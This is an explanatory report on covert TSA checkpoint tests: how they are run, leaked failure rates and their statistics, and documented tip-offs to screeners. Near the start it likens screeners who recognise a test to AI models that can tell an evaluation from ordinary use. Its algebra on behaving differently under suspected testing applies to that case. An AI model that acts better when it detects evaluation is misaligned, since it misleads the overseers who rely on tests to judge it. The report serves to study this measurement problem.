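# What covert airport screening tests show about adversarial tests that the tested party can anticipate

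## How covert checkpoint tests work and who runs them

In a covert test of an airport checkpoint, undercover staff try to carry a forbidden object, such as a gun or a simulated bomb, past screeners who don't know a test is under way. Testers call the object a threat item. In the United States, the practice goes back to the Federal Aviation Administration, which used a "red team" (people who act as the adversary to find weaknesses) to check whether airport screening caught explosives and other threats. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it the job of screening passengers and bags. TSA started its own covert tests in September 2002 and had run more than 20,000 by June 2007, according to *Transportation Security* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body.

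A covert test shows how screening ordinarily works only if screeners treat the tester like any other passenger. At some airports, auditors have found reasons to doubt that they do. Evaluations of AI models have a similar problem, since a model may be able to tell an evaluation from ordinary use.

### One test from start to finish

For GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), auditors observed 26 TSA tests at five airports and reviewed the agency's guidance. Each test follows a written scenario that specifies details such as its aim, the threat item and how the tester will carry it. The item may be on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag or in checked baggage. In tests run by TSA's Inspection office, headquarters specialists build every item and pack it the same way each time, and testers learn a background story for their trip.

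The testing team then tells the local police and the Federal Security Director, the senior TSA official responsible for the airport, that a test is about to start, so somebody at the airport always knows in advance. In 2008 the police typically got about half an hour's notice and the Director five minutes, and both were instructed not to tell the screeners. TSA officials said the notice was for security and safety, which is understandable because a screener may find what looks like a bomb in a crowded terminal.

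The tester then joins the queue. An officer checks the boarding pass against the tester's identification. The tester walks through a metal detector or a body scanner while the carry-on bag goes through an X-ray machine. An alarm should lead to further checks, such as a pat-down, a bag search or a swab for traces of explosive. The screeners pass if they find the item, at which point the tester reveals his or her identity, and fail if the tester gets it past the checkpoint. In tests of checked baggage, the testers step in as soon as screeners miss the item, so the bag never reaches the aircraft. The detection rate is the share of tests in which screeners found and stopped the item, and the failure rate is the remainder.

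After the test, the team meets with the screeners and their supervisors, shows them the threat item and lets them handle it, takes questions, and reviews the correct procedure if something went wrong. The testers also collect information on why the screeners passed or failed. Under a system that TSA introduced in 2016, testers from its Security Operations office record the exact task that failed and attribute the failure to the screener's lack of knowledge, lack of skill, or failure to give the step enough importance. The recorded cause is much less certain than the pass or fail result. GAO observed visiting testers choosing a cause by default after ruling out the other two.

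Federal law bars a screener who fails a covert test from performing the screening function he or she failed until completing remedial training. The testing team gives the names of screeners who fail to the Federal Security Director.

### Who does the testing

Two of the testing bodies belong to TSA. One of them, Inspection, may test any part of the screening system, including the people, machines and written procedures. It bases its scenarios on current threat intelligence and has traditionally reported directly to TSA's leadership. For one scenario in fiscal year 2016, its testers ran 280 tests at larger airports to learn whether certain types of assembled explosive device could get through in carry-on luggage.

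Security Operations, the office in charge of the checkpoints, has had a narrower aim, to test whether screeners follow the standard operating procedures. Local airport staff ran most of its tests, and visiting headquarters teams repeated some scenarios as a check. The office sent detection rates every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending, and briefed TSA's leaders from time to time. In July 2018 TSA began to move these testing programmes into Inspection.

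The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits TSA from outside the agency but within the same department. John Roth, the Inspector General at the time, told a Senate committee about eight covert testing audits since 2004. Roth (2016) explained in *Frustrated Travelers* that the 2015 round examined both the software that marks possible threats on a generic outline of the passenger's body and the screeners who have to resolve what it flags. OIG makes recommendations to TSA and reports its results to the congressional committees that oversee the agency.

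GAO is outside the executive branch and reports to Congress, often at the request of particular members. Its investigators have run their own tests at checkpoints and on checked baggage. GAO also audits how TSA runs its tests. These audits are a better public source than GAO's own tests on how a covert test can go wrong, because the auditors watched tests in the terminal and afterwards asked screeners what they had noticed.

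### Finding weaknesses, measuring performance, training staff

TSA has used covert tests to find weaknesses in the system, measure screeners' performance and train them. On the day GAO published its 2008 audit of Inspection's tests, the agency gave only the first aim, stating that the programme exists to probe vulnerabilities and "is not a test of how good our officers are" (TSA, 2008). That fairly describes Inspection's aim, but it is less convincing from the point of view of an officer who fails and loses a screening function until retrained. When TSA authorised Federal Security Directors to run local tests in 2004, it openly wanted them to serve the other two aims, training screeners and measuring their performance.

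A test designed for one aim can serve another badly. To find weaknesses, testers should use difficult scenarios and new threat items in places where screening is likely to fail. TSA officials told GAO that they did not want airports to pass every test, since a perfect score would suggest that the tests were too easy to reveal anything. But the failure rate on deliberately hard tests is a poor estimate of how often screeners miss things in general. Inspection's early results also had a sampling problem, because the testers had not chosen times or checkpoints at random. GAO concluded that each airport's results were a snapshot and should not count as a measurement of that airport's or any officer's performance.

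TSA redesigned its local tests in 2007 to produce a national statistic. The new programme included basic, intermediate and advanced tests, but the agency planned performance measures only for the less difficult ones because it expected low pass rates on the hardest category and did not want to judge the system by them.

Training also interferes with measurement. Screeners handle the mock device in the post-test review so that they are more likely to spot the next one like it. A screener's next result with that device therefore partly tests her memory, and is a weak guide to how she would deal with something unfamiliar. Inspection's analysts now discard results from officers who have already been tested with the same item.

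Which results count also depends on the test's purpose. In 2008, if an inspector attributed a miss to a machine that had not alarmed, Inspection declared the test invalid and left the equipment failure out of its database. That is reasonable for grading screeners, who should not be blamed for a broken detector, but odd for finding weaknesses in airport security, since a detector that fails to alarm is one. Officials replied that the mock item might have been badly made, in which case the machine was right not to alarm. GAO still recommended recording the failures.

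TSA has since tried to build a test used only for measurement. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA concluded that the results from local staff and from headquarters teams were not reliable enough for national analysis, and in March 2020 it developed Index Testing, which tracks detection rates for certain threat items over time at selected airports.

### When knowing about a test matters

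A covert test shows how security staff work on an ordinary day, but only if they don't find out about it. In an announced inspection, staff can prepare, so inspectors learn what they can do when they are ready. In an open exercise, everyone taking part knows that the attack is staged, and the purpose is usually practice or coordination. Agencies sometimes combine methods. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, evaluated radiation detection at the country's 22 busiest seaports both covertly and overtly.

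Screeners can find out about a test in two ways. *Forewarning* means that someone tells them a test is coming or what it will look like. *Test recognition* means that they work it out for themselves from cues, which are features more common in tests than in normal operation. Both are different from the general knowledge that covert tests exist, which every screener has and which may be useful. An official of the British transport security directorate told GAO that covert tests encourage staff to be vigilant, and a screener who thinks any passenger might be a tester has a reason to look carefully at all of them.

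Recognising a tester distorts the result of a covert test only if the screener also acts differently when she suspects a test, which this report calls *conditional behaviour*. If she realises that a man is a tester but searches his suitcase as she would any other, the result still reflects her usual work. Conditional behaviour is also harmless to the measurement if she cannot tell testers from passengers, because a screener who is careless whenever she thinks nobody is checking will be careless with the tester too, and the test will show it.

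A little algebra makes this exact. Let *d*₁ be the detection rate when screeners suspect a test and *d*₀ the rate when they do not. Let *r* be the share of tests in which they suspect one, and *f* the share of real attacks that they would take for a test. If suspicion is the only thing that separates the two situations, then:

- measured detection rate = *r*·*d*₁ + (1 − *r*)·*d*₀
- detection rate against real attackers = *f*·*d*₁ + (1 − *f*)·*d*₀
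- error = (*r* − *f*)(*d*₁ − *d*₀)

The error is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. The factor *r* − *f* is zero when testers arouse no more suspicion of a test than real attackers would, and *d*₁ − *d*₀ is zero when suspicion doesn't change the search. In a hypothetical example, screeners catch 90% of items when they suspect a test and 60% when they don't. They recognize half of the tests and never mistake a real attacker for a tester. The tests would then show a detection rate of 75%, while the rate for real attackers would be 60%. Forewarning raises *r*, just as recognizing testers does.

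A covert test can also mislead for other reasons, such as unrealistic threat items or a bad sample of airports. The error is harder to deal with when screeners recognize the test, because a rate of 75% looks the same whether or not half of them knew they were being tested.

### What the public can know about the results

Very little of what these tests find is public. For the 2019 audit, the Department of Homeland Security classified detection rates and the vulnerabilities behind them. It labelled other material, such as screening procedures, details of its risk assessments and results for individual airports, "sensitive security information", which also cannot be released without authorisation. GAO therefore writes a classified report first and publishes a version with the restricted material removed some months later. In the public version of the 2019 audit, GAO could say that airport staff's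 own checkpoint tests produced higher detection rates than the visiting teams' tests, but it could not give the rates or the size of the gap.

OIG publishes less about its tests. The unclassified summary of the 2017 checkpoint tests (DHS OIG, 2017) reports vulnerabilities in screener performance, equipment and procedures. It also mentions eight recommendations but withholds their content. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) has nearly the same wording, with three recommendations. Roth described the secret 2015 results to senators as "troubling and disappointing". The failure rates that newspapers quote for the OIG tests come mostly from leaks. For the 2017 round, International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites only an unnamed source who had spoken to ABC News.

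Withholding the details makes sense because an attacker could use them as instructions, but the restrictions can go further than that reason supports. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the department had classified a key finding from OIG's latest red-team tests as Top Secret in 2025 and limited it to 13 people. The list included three members of Congress and seven department employees, but not the leadership of TSA, the agency that would have to fix the problem.

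An outside reader can therefore learn how the tests work, roughly how many there have been, which broad parts of the system failed and what the auditors thought of the method, but not the detection rates. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Aviation Risk Mitigation and Security Act* (2025), would partly change that, though PolicySoup's *ARMS Act* page lists it as still in committee. The bill would set up test scenarios for finding vulnerabilities and a separate long-term programme that uses a fixed set of threats to judge effectiveness from year to year. TSA would have to publish an overall pass rate and failure rate every year for the largest airports. As drafted, those rates would come from the vulnerability scenarios, which can change with each year's risk assessment. A fall in the failure rate might therefore mean better screening or just easier tests.

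## What the published failure rates measure

The best corroborated leaked failure rates come from a classified TSA report on three airports, which USA Today obtained in October 2007. AviationPros' *Most fake bombs missed by screeners* (2007) carries the newspaper's story, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Screeners Not Finding Most Fake Bombs* (2007) reports that TSA confirmed the results.

Two figures for Newark are less certain. The Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper, took the first from TSA's confidential inspection reports, and SecurityInfoWatch summarised its story. The second, in The Seattle Times' *Airport screeners fail to see most test bombs* (2006), came from anonymous security officials. AviationPros' *Feds Probe Leak of Airport Screeners' Test Results* reported that TSA then opened an inquiry into who had leaked the second figure, which it probably would not have done if the number were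 invented.

Both figures for the Inspector General's own tests come from ABC News. For the 2015 round, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) relied on officials briefed on the results. The 2017 figure is less well sourced. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) relied on one source, who said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. When ABC asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark," so the number was the reporters' guess, which the source didn't correct.

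Roth (2015), in *TSA: Security Gaps*, and Bumgardner (2019), in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*, gave the number of airports in those rounds in public statements to Congress. FOX 9's *Minneapolis airport fails 95 percent of security tests, sources say* adds a figure for Minneapolis from unnamed sources.

| Where and when | Who tested | Items missed | Source |
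|---|---|---|---|
| Newark, June–September 2004 | TSA | 81 of 327 (25%) | SecurityInfoWatch |
| Los Angeles, late 2005 to autumn 2006 | TSA | about 75% of about 70 | AviationPros |
| Chicago O'Hare, same period | TSA | about 60% of about 75 | AviationPros |
| San Francisco, same period | TSA | about 20% of about 145 | AviationPros |
| Newark, 19 October 2006 | TSA | 20 of 22 (91%) | The Seattle Times |
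| Eight airports, reported June 2015 | OIG | 67 of 70 (96%) | Fishel and colleagues; Roth |
| Minneapolis, June 2017 | TSA headquarters team | 17 of 18 (94%) | FOX 9 |
| 20 airports, reported November 2017 | OIG | roughly 80%, number of tests unknown | Kerley and Cook; Bumgardner |

PJ Media's *Bombs Away! TSA Fails to Find Mock Bombs-Again* (2007) reports a 90% failure rate for simulated weapons in Denver in early 2007, but takes the figure second-hand from a local television station.

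Reports based on leaks can get details wrong even when the headline number is right. Fishel and colleagues reported failures at "dozens" of the busiest airports and described the testers as Homeland Security "Red Teams". Roth testified that the tests took place at eight airports and that the testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training".

### What the Inspector General has published

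The public documents of the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) contain none of these rates. In its summary of the 2015 round, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), OIG withheld even the number of tests and the names of the airports. It made one recommendation but did not say what it was. The 2017 summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness*, and OIG's 2022 summary also give no rates. The 2022 summary covers checked baggage, so it could not have updated the checkpoint figures anyway.

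Without numbers, readers can judge the results only by the adjectives used to describe them. In February 2008, four months after the leak about Los Angeles and Chicago, OIG published a summary of another round of secret tests. beSpacific's *DHS OIG Audit of Airport Passenger and Checked Baggage Screening Performance* quotes the summary as promising to improve "an already strong" screening process. Roth was much harsher about the 2015 results. Screening may have become worse, or a different Inspector General may have chosen blunter words.

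The general finding that testers exposed serious weaknesses still has good official support. Peter Neffenger, who took over TSA in 2015, accepted OIG's conclusions about technology, training and procedures, according to Government Executive (2015). In the same article, Roth said that TSA's own covert tests meant that "none of this came as a surprise". Bumgardner, a senior OIG audit official, told Congress that the findings of OIG's four rounds of testing since 2014 matched those of TSA's internal tests.

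The exact failure rate reported for the 2015 tests came from an anonymous leak. Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, would not describe the results and said only that such numbers "never look good out of context", according to Fox News. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that year, a speaker gave the leaked figure without mentioning its anonymous source, stating that screening "was wrong 96 percent of the time", according to the hearing record.

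### What 70 tests can show

If the leaked count for 2015 is right, screeners found the item in 3 of 70 tests, a detection rate of 4.3%. Somewhat better screening could have produced such a low figure by chance, and a confidence interval indicates how much better.

For 3 detections in 70 tests, the exact 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 0.9% to 12.0%. It comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count, assuming the chance of detection is the same in every test. If the true rate were 12.0%, screeners would have a 2.5% chance of finding three items or fewer, and if it were 0.9%, they would have a 2.5% chance of finding three or more.

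Seventy tests are therefore enough to rule out a detection rate of 50%, but not to distinguish 2% from 10%. Even at the top of the interval, screeners would miss 88% of such items. The same calculation for Newark in October 2006, where screeners found 2 items in 22 tests, gives a wider interval of 1% to 29%.

Chance also cannot explain why San Francisco did so much better than Los Angeles. With the approximate sample sizes in the leaked report, the intervals for the failure rate are roughly 14% to 27% at San Francisco and 63% to 85% at Los Angeles. But these intervals don't show what caused the difference. San Francisco's screeners worked for a private company, and some readers took the result as an argument for private screening. The department's first Inspector General, Clark Kent Ervin, warned against this conclusion. In *Did TSA Tip Off Airport Screeners About Covert Testing?* (Ervin,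 2007), he told a House committee that his office had found no appreciable difference between private and federal screeners.

The leaked report offered constant practice as another explanation. According to passages reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier, San Francisco's screeners faced tests several times a day, and TSA's analysts thought this made them more suspicious and better at recognising bomb parts. Schneier (2007), in *New TSA Report*, thought repeated testing was a good idea. Ervin raised the possibility that tip-offs were the explanation, since OIG had substantiated claims that San Francisco screeners were tipped off about tests.

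The interval of 0.9% to 12.0% accounts only for chance variation in 70 independent tests. In practice, a team visits an airport and runs several tests on the same equipment, perhaps with the same screeners, so one badly trained shift can account for several failures. If results at the same airport had a correlation of 0.2, seventy tests spread evenly over eight airports would carry about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the interval should be wider.

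Roth said that the 2015 results were consistent across every airport, which suggests that such grouping mattered little. But there were so few detections that the results could hardly have varied much. If the leaked count covers his eight airports, at least five of them detected nothing.

Results of the 2004 tests at Newark varied widely by week and by terminal. Screeners passed 97% of tests in the week of the July 4 holiday and 40% in the week of September 5. If the underlying pass rate had stayed at 75%, with about 20 tests a week, a weekly result would rarely have fallen below 55% by chance. Failure rates also ranged from 15% at two checkpoints in Terminal B to 33% in Terminal C. Testing only one terminal, or only the first week of July, would have given a misleading estimate for the airport, however narrow the confidence interval.

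The choice of scenario can matter even more. Suppose screeners find 90% of one type of item and 5% of another. Tests split evenly between the two would show a detection rate of about 48%, while tests with only the harder item would show 5%. Running 7,000 tests instead of 70 would make each figure more precise without bringing them closer together. For 2015, the public knows only that the items were mock explosives or banned weapons, with no breakdown.

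An ordinary confidence interval also assumes that the testers did not decide when to stop based on the results. FOX 9's sources said that the Minneapolis team ended its tests once the failure rate reached 95%. Stopping once the rate is high enough tends to inflate the reported rate. With 17 misses in 18 tests, the effect can't have been large, but it is a reason not to treat the tests as an ordinary sample.

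### From failed tests to successful attacks

People who quote these rates often treat them as an attacker's odds. The newspaper columnist Mitch Albom did so with the Los Angeles figure. Albom, in *This failure should sound the alarms*, asked why terrorists would go anywhere else "with a 75% chance of success". Applied to the 2015 leak, the argument would be:

1. Testers got their items past the checkpoint in about 95% of tests.
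2. The checkpoints they tested resemble those an attacker would face.
3. Attackers would bring similar items and hide them about as well.
4. Screeners would be no better at stopping an attacker than a tester with the same item.
5. An attacker who gets past the checkpoint will complete the attack.
6. Therefore about 95% of attackers would succeed.

The count in the opening premise comes from anonymous officials, but the official reaction makes it believable. It is also reasonable to assume that checkpoints resembled one another in 2015, because OIG tested airports of different sizes, including some of the largest, and both federal and private screeners. Attackers can choose an airport too, so a random sample of airports would not necessarily give a better estimate of the threat. GAO (2008) reported that TSA's Inspection office chose its test sites partly by the likelihood of a terrorist attack,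 which makes its results less useful as a national average but more useful for this argument.

TSA has mostly disputed the assumption about skill. In early 2013, one of its testers got a fake bomb through a checkpoint at Newark, including a pat-down, and the press reported it. John Pistole, then head of the agency, told a U.S. House subcommittee that such testers were "super terrorists". He said they knew exactly what the technology could detect and what the screening rules were, and could conceal items in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could.

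Pistole was describing TSA's own red team, and his objection has merit there because the team's members work for the agency that writes the procedures. Fishel and colleagues printed the objection alongside the 2015 OIG tests, but it is much weaker against those tests because Roth's auditors had no special training. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Not to Red Team* (2016) reasonably concluded from this that the auditors were not especially skilled red teamers.

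GAO had already tried to meet the objection in 2007. Its investigators planned their tests from public information about TSA's procedures and bought the materials for less than $150, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airport tests reveal major security flaws*. They carried components of liquid-based bombs past screeners at 19 airports. They did this without inside knowledge, although they were still professional investigators and would still have had to build the bombs.

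Another, more general reply to Pistole is that a test ought to find the worst weakness, because attackers don't pick a method at random. Suppose there are ten ways to carry something through a checkpoint, and screeners catch 95% of attempts by nine of them and 5% by the tenth. The average detection rate is 86%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth way will get through 19 times out of 20. A tester who uses inside knowledge to find it has done the job well, because an attacker might find it by patience or luck.

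This reply justifies the difficult test, but it doesn't make the 95% figure a good forecast of how many attackers would get through. In the example, if one attacker in five discovers the weak point and the others choose among the nine better-guarded methods, 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5%, or 23%, get through. Pistole can be right that few attackers would find a given weakness even if his critics are right that TSA should fix it. They disagree about how likely an attacker is to find it, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

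The formula from the previous section also applies to the assumption that screeners treat attackers and testers alike. If screeners sometimes recognised the 2015 testers and searched them more carefully, the measured 4.3% was higher than their detection rate for people they didn't suspect. But recognition could have raised that rate by at most about four percentage points. Tip-offs could have inflated San Francisco's detection rate much more, accounting for a large part of its roughly 80%.

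Real attackers could also be easier to catch than testers, because they have much more to fear and may be visibly nervous. French police briefly questioned Richard Reid, the "shoe bomber", before his flight to Miami, although they then let him board.

Reid's case also shows that an attacker can get past the checkpoint and still fail. He boarded the aircraft with explosives in his shoes, and passengers and crew stopped him. TSA makes this point whenever a bad result leaks. After the Minneapolis tests, it replied that checkpoint tests cover "but one element of a security process" (Fox News, *Minneapolis airport TSA reportedly failed 95 percent of security tests*). Bumgardner counts 20 layers of security, including air marshals and dogs. For illustration, if intelligence work stopped half of all attackers before they reached the airport, and half of the devices that got past the checkpoint failed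 or were stopped on board, a 95% chance of passing the checkpoint would become about a 24% chance of a successful attack.

The other layers that come before the checkpoint do little against an attacker whom no intelligence agency has noticed, so stopping that attacker depends mostly on the screeners. Roth pointed out that 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 2001 were unknown to the intelligence agencies, and concluded that there is "no easy substitute for the checkpoint".

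Even a correct estimate of an attacker's odds would apply only to people who attempt an attack. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that screening was always largely a deterrent. A checkpoint that catches half of all bombs may deter a group that can't risk losing its people. Covert tests cannot measure this deterrence, because the testers try to get through regardless of their chances.

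### Why the rates do not form a trend

Screeners missed 25% of items in 2004, 60% to 91% at most of the tested airports in 2005 and 2006, 96% in 2015 and perhaps 80% in 2017. The tests differed in almost every respect that affects the result, so the apparent long decline and slight recovery may not reflect changes in screeners' performance.

The tests became harder. Kip Hawley, who ran TSA in 2007, told a House hearing that testers had moved from fully assembled bombs to small component parts. His spokeswoman called the Los Angeles and Chicago figures "somewhat misleading" because they did not reflect screeners' improved ability to find bombs. Schneier agreed that the tests were harder but still called the results "miserable numbers". The harder tests' results can't be compared with those from earlier years, but a 75% failure rate is still not a good result.

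The published failure rate can change with the mix of test items. The USA Today story cites tests from early 2002 in which screeners missed 60% of fake bombs, and a report on tests later that year in which they missed 24% of fake bombs, dynamite and guns. TSA took over screening between the two sets of tests, so screeners may have improved, but adding guns to the count could explain some or all of the drop.

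The Inspector General's rounds also had different targets. The 2015 round concentrated on body scanners, while the stated target in 2017 was checkpoint screening equipment and screener performance in general, at more than twice as many airports. Kerley and Cook's source described 2017 as an improvement on 2015, but the public evidence can't show whether screening improved, because the tests differed, the sample size is unknown and the rate is only "in the ballpark".

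The published statistics on screening at Newark have different denominators and could be used to support very different conclusions. Between the airport's two sets of covert tests, more than 97% of its 1,234 screeners passed their annual examinations, according to AviationPros' *Newark Airport Screeners Have Better Than 97 Percent Pass Rate* (2005). Those examinations were announced and tested whether screeners knew the procedures. In 2012, undercover TSA employees from other airports watched Newark's screeners at work. KTAR's *Some security lapses at Newark Airport* (2012) reported that the screeners carried out standard pat-downs properly 16.7% of the time and dealt correctly with prohibited items in a quarter of cases.

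Leaked results are also a poor sample of all tests. The five TSA results from 2004 to 2006 in the table cover about 640 tests, around 3% of the more than 20,000 that the agency had run by mid-2007. An official who wants to expose a problem has more reason to leak a 91% failure rate than a 10% one. San Francisco's good result became public only because it was in the same document as two bad ones.

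In 2007, Ervin described to Congress three rounds of tests that are the closest thing to a proper time series. After the attacks of September 2001, the Transportation Department's Inspector General, Ken Mead, sent undercover auditors to airports around the country. Ervin sent his own teams to the same airports in 2003 to learn whether federal screeners did better than the private ones they had replaced. The results, he said, were "exactly the same, to the decimal point". He sent teams back before he left office in 2004, and their results, which arrived in spring 2005, were the same again.

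The public version of Ervin's audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Passenger and Baggage Screening Procedures At Domestic Airports* (2004), supports part of this account. It describes hundreds of checkpoint and baggage tests between July and November 2003 and states that the checkpoint tests copied the earlier method "to the extent practicable". Shackelford's *Technology required to improve passenger baggage screening*, a law firm's summary of the follow-up audit, says that travellers were not much safer than in 2003. Testing the same airports with nearly the same method removes most of the problems that spoil the other comparisons.

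The exact match is harder to take literally. Even if screeners' ability had not changed, the results should have varied a little by chance. With 300 tests in each round and a constant detection rate of 50%, two rounds would produce the same number of detections only about 3% of the time, and three rounds about once in 800. The match may have been a coincidence, or Ervin may have been speaking loosely about rates that were very close. The figures were still classified when he testified, so outsiders could not check. Either way, his account is reasonable evidence that replacing the private screeners with federal ones made little difference to the results of these tests.

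OIG later made a similar comparison for checked baggage. Its 2014 tests showed no improvement since its 2009 audit, although TSA reported spending $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training in between.

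## When screeners are told that a test is coming

Comparing two rounds of covert tests makes sense only if the screeners were equally unprepared for both. OIG has documented three cases that give reason to doubt they were. Staff at San Francisco passed on descriptions of testers in 2003 and 2004, and managers at Jackson, Mississippi, warned screeners in February 2004. In April 2006, TSA headquarters emailed a description of OIG's own testers to staff around the country.

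### Cameras at San Francisco

San Francisco was the only major airport in a pilot programme for private screening, and its screeners worked for Covenant Aviation Security. On 6 February 2003 a security breach emptied the airport's largest terminal and affected more than 40 flights, costing an estimated $800,000. Later that month, journalists ran their own unauthorised tests at the checkpoints. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) traces the tip-offs to the airport's response.

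TSA's second-in-command at the airport arranged for Covenant staff, who watched the surveillance cameras from a control room, to tell checkpoint supervisors whenever a covert test began. TSA managers said they wanted these camera operators to be able to react at once if somebody got past a checkpoint without proper screening. For the same reason, they had the operators follow testers through the terminal from camera to camera.

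Between August 2003 and May 2004 the operators went further and broadcast the testers' descriptions and locations to the checkpoints. The Jerusalem Post reported that they sometimes also described how the testers had hidden their items. Following a tester on camera may help contain a breach, but it is hard to see how describing her to the screeners would. OIG found that the broadcasts helped supervisors identify testers and pass the tests.

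TSA's managers said that they had never told Covenant to broadcast descriptions, and that the company's employees had made any such broadcasts on their own. Covenant's staff gave OIG evidence that a member of TSA's local management had given the order orally. Both sides stood to gain from good results, because officials at the airport were then trying to show that private screeners were at least as good as TSA's. OIG referred the question of the managers' involvement to its criminal and misconduct investigators. AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007) states that TSA's second-in-command orchestrated the tip-offs, but the audit ties him only to the notices that a test was starting.

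The descriptions stopped in May 2004, after a control-room employee refused to pass them on and urged Covenant's managers to step in. The start-of-test notices continued until January 2005, when a new rule barred control-room operators from telling the checkpoints about a test. TSA still told the control room.

These dates affect two of Ervin's claims. He said that private and federal screeners did equally well, relying partly on a national round of tests during which OIG tested San Francisco in August 2003. If the San Francisco tests counted towards that comparison, some of the private screeners' results came from an airport where staff were describing the testers. He also suggested that the documented warnings might explain San Francisco's later failure rate of only 20%, but those later tests took place in late 2005 and 2006, so the warnings cannot explain it unless the practice resumed.

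### A morning briefing in Jackson

In September 2006 a Mississippi newspaper, The Clarion-Ledger, reported claims by current and former TSA employees that screeners at the Jackson airport knew about covert tests in advance. TSA's Inspection office investigated and cleared the airport's Federal Security Director of disclosing anything. The DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) had at first left the matter to TSA, but took it up after Bennie Thompson, a Mississippi congressman, asked a second time. Its report, *TSA's Management of Aviation Security Activities at Jackson-Evers International* (2008), was much harsher on the airport's managers than TSA's investigation had been.

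On 12 February 2004, TSA's testers ran five tests at Jackson's two passenger checkpoints, and the screeners passed all five. Some employees told OIG that managers had asked them to be vigilant because the red team was in the area. Supervisors had also held a briefing that morning. Some people remembered only a general instruction to be on their "P's and Q's". Others recalled being told the type of threat item, the number and sex of the testers, or when to expect them. Just before the tests began, several managers came to watch the checkpoints, and screeners said this was unusual.

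OIG gathered these accounts about three years later, and some details don't fit. One screener remembered being warned that the tests would come between 9:00 and 11:00, but they began at 11:15. Still, several employees agreed on the main point, and the managers' appearance at the checkpoints makes it more believable.

TSA had tested two smaller airports that Jackson supervised on the two previous days, Hattiesburg on 10 February and Meridian on 11 February. Jackson's senior managers suggested that screeners from those airports had come to Jackson for remedial training and talked about the tests. A TSA spokesman instead told AviationPros that Jackson screeners on temporary duty at the smaller airports had seen the testers and told their colleagues when they came back.

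Either story could explain how the news first reached Jackson, but not why managers repeated it to screeners. Middle managers said they had shared the information as training. OIG rejected this explanation because Jackson had not yet been tested, so any such training would have prepared screeners for the test. OIG could not establish with certainty where the information came from, but it concluded that managers had deliberately tried to improve the results because they worried about how a poor performance would look.

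To address this, TSA stopped testing neighbouring airports in quick succession. It could do so partly because its Inspection office had grown from five full-time covert testers in 2002 to 22 in 2006.

### The email of 28 April 2006

In spring 2006, OIG's auditors set out to test 14 airports between 24 April and 14 July. They visited Charleston on 24 April, Savannah on 26 April, and Jacksonville on 27 and 28 April. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) reconstructs how a warning about them spread:

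1. Airport and airline security staff circulated a description of the testers, whom they took for employees of the Department of Transportation or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).
2. The Federal Security Director at Minneapolis-St. Paul sent these notices to NetHub, the TSA headquarters unit that relayed operational messages to more than 400 airports. His subject line was "TEST WARNING".
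3. NetHub's acting assistant general manager took the message to an aide of the head of Security Operations and asked for approval to send it to the field.
4. NetHub added an introduction, changed the subject line to "NOTICE OF POSSIBLE SECURITY TEST" and sent the email to about 388 TSA addresses at 2:51 p.m. on 28 April.
5. The head of Security Operations, who had not approved it, had it recalled within 14 minutes. At least 187 people received it anyway.

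The email described how the testers worked and gave a detail staff could use to recognise one of them. It asked airports to alert the people checking documents and ended, "We are getting the word out."

OIG found that at least four TSA officials at three of the eleven airports still on its list had received the email. It did not establish whether those officials told any screeners. It also did not trace how far the original alert had spread among airport police and airlines, so staff at the other eight airports may have heard about the testers too.

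Nobody at TSA told OIG about the email. The head of Security Operations knew that OIG was running tests, and so did TSA's liaison to the testing team, who also knew about the email. If either had reported it, the auditors could have changed their testers or methods before going to the remaining airports. The failure to report the email probably harmed the tests more than the 14 minutes that passed before it was recalled.

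### The hearing and TSA's defence

The House Committee on Homeland Security questioned TSA about the email at a hearing on 14 November 2007, the record of which was printed as *Cover blown* (2009). Kip Hawley, then head of TSA, told the committee, "There is no tip off and no cheating," although the investigation was still under way. According to *Oral Testimony of Administrator Kip Hawley on Covert Testing* (Hawley, 2007), the employee who sent the email knew nothing about OIG's tests, and Michael Restovich, the head of Security Operations, had the email recalled as soon as he found out about it.

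Members of both parties were unconvinced. Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing* reported that Hawley admitted a management mistake but denied a breach of integrity. Al Green, a Texas Democrat, replied that "the truth is the cover was blown." Thompson, who by then chaired the committee, accused the government of trying to "cheat its way through its mid-term exams". AviationPros' *TSA chief promises to protect screeners* reported that members also said Restovich should have told Hawley about the problem immediately.

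TSA gave a fuller defence in its comments on OIG's draft report. It first denied that the email had compromised the tests, since there was no evidence that it had. OIG answered that the email revealed the testers' methods and appearance, and that the auditors had no chance to change them because TSA hadn't told them about it. The two sides seem to have meant different things by "compromised". The tests had clearly lost some of their secrecy, as OIG said, but TSA was right that nobody had shown a change in the results.

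TSA also blamed the leak on airport police, who had circulated their alert a day before NetHub's email. OIG agreed that the warning came from outside TSA, but said TSA should have stopped and reported it instead of sending it to 388 more people. OIG added that some TSA officials who knew about the tests had seen the earlier alert on the day it went out and had kept quiet then too.

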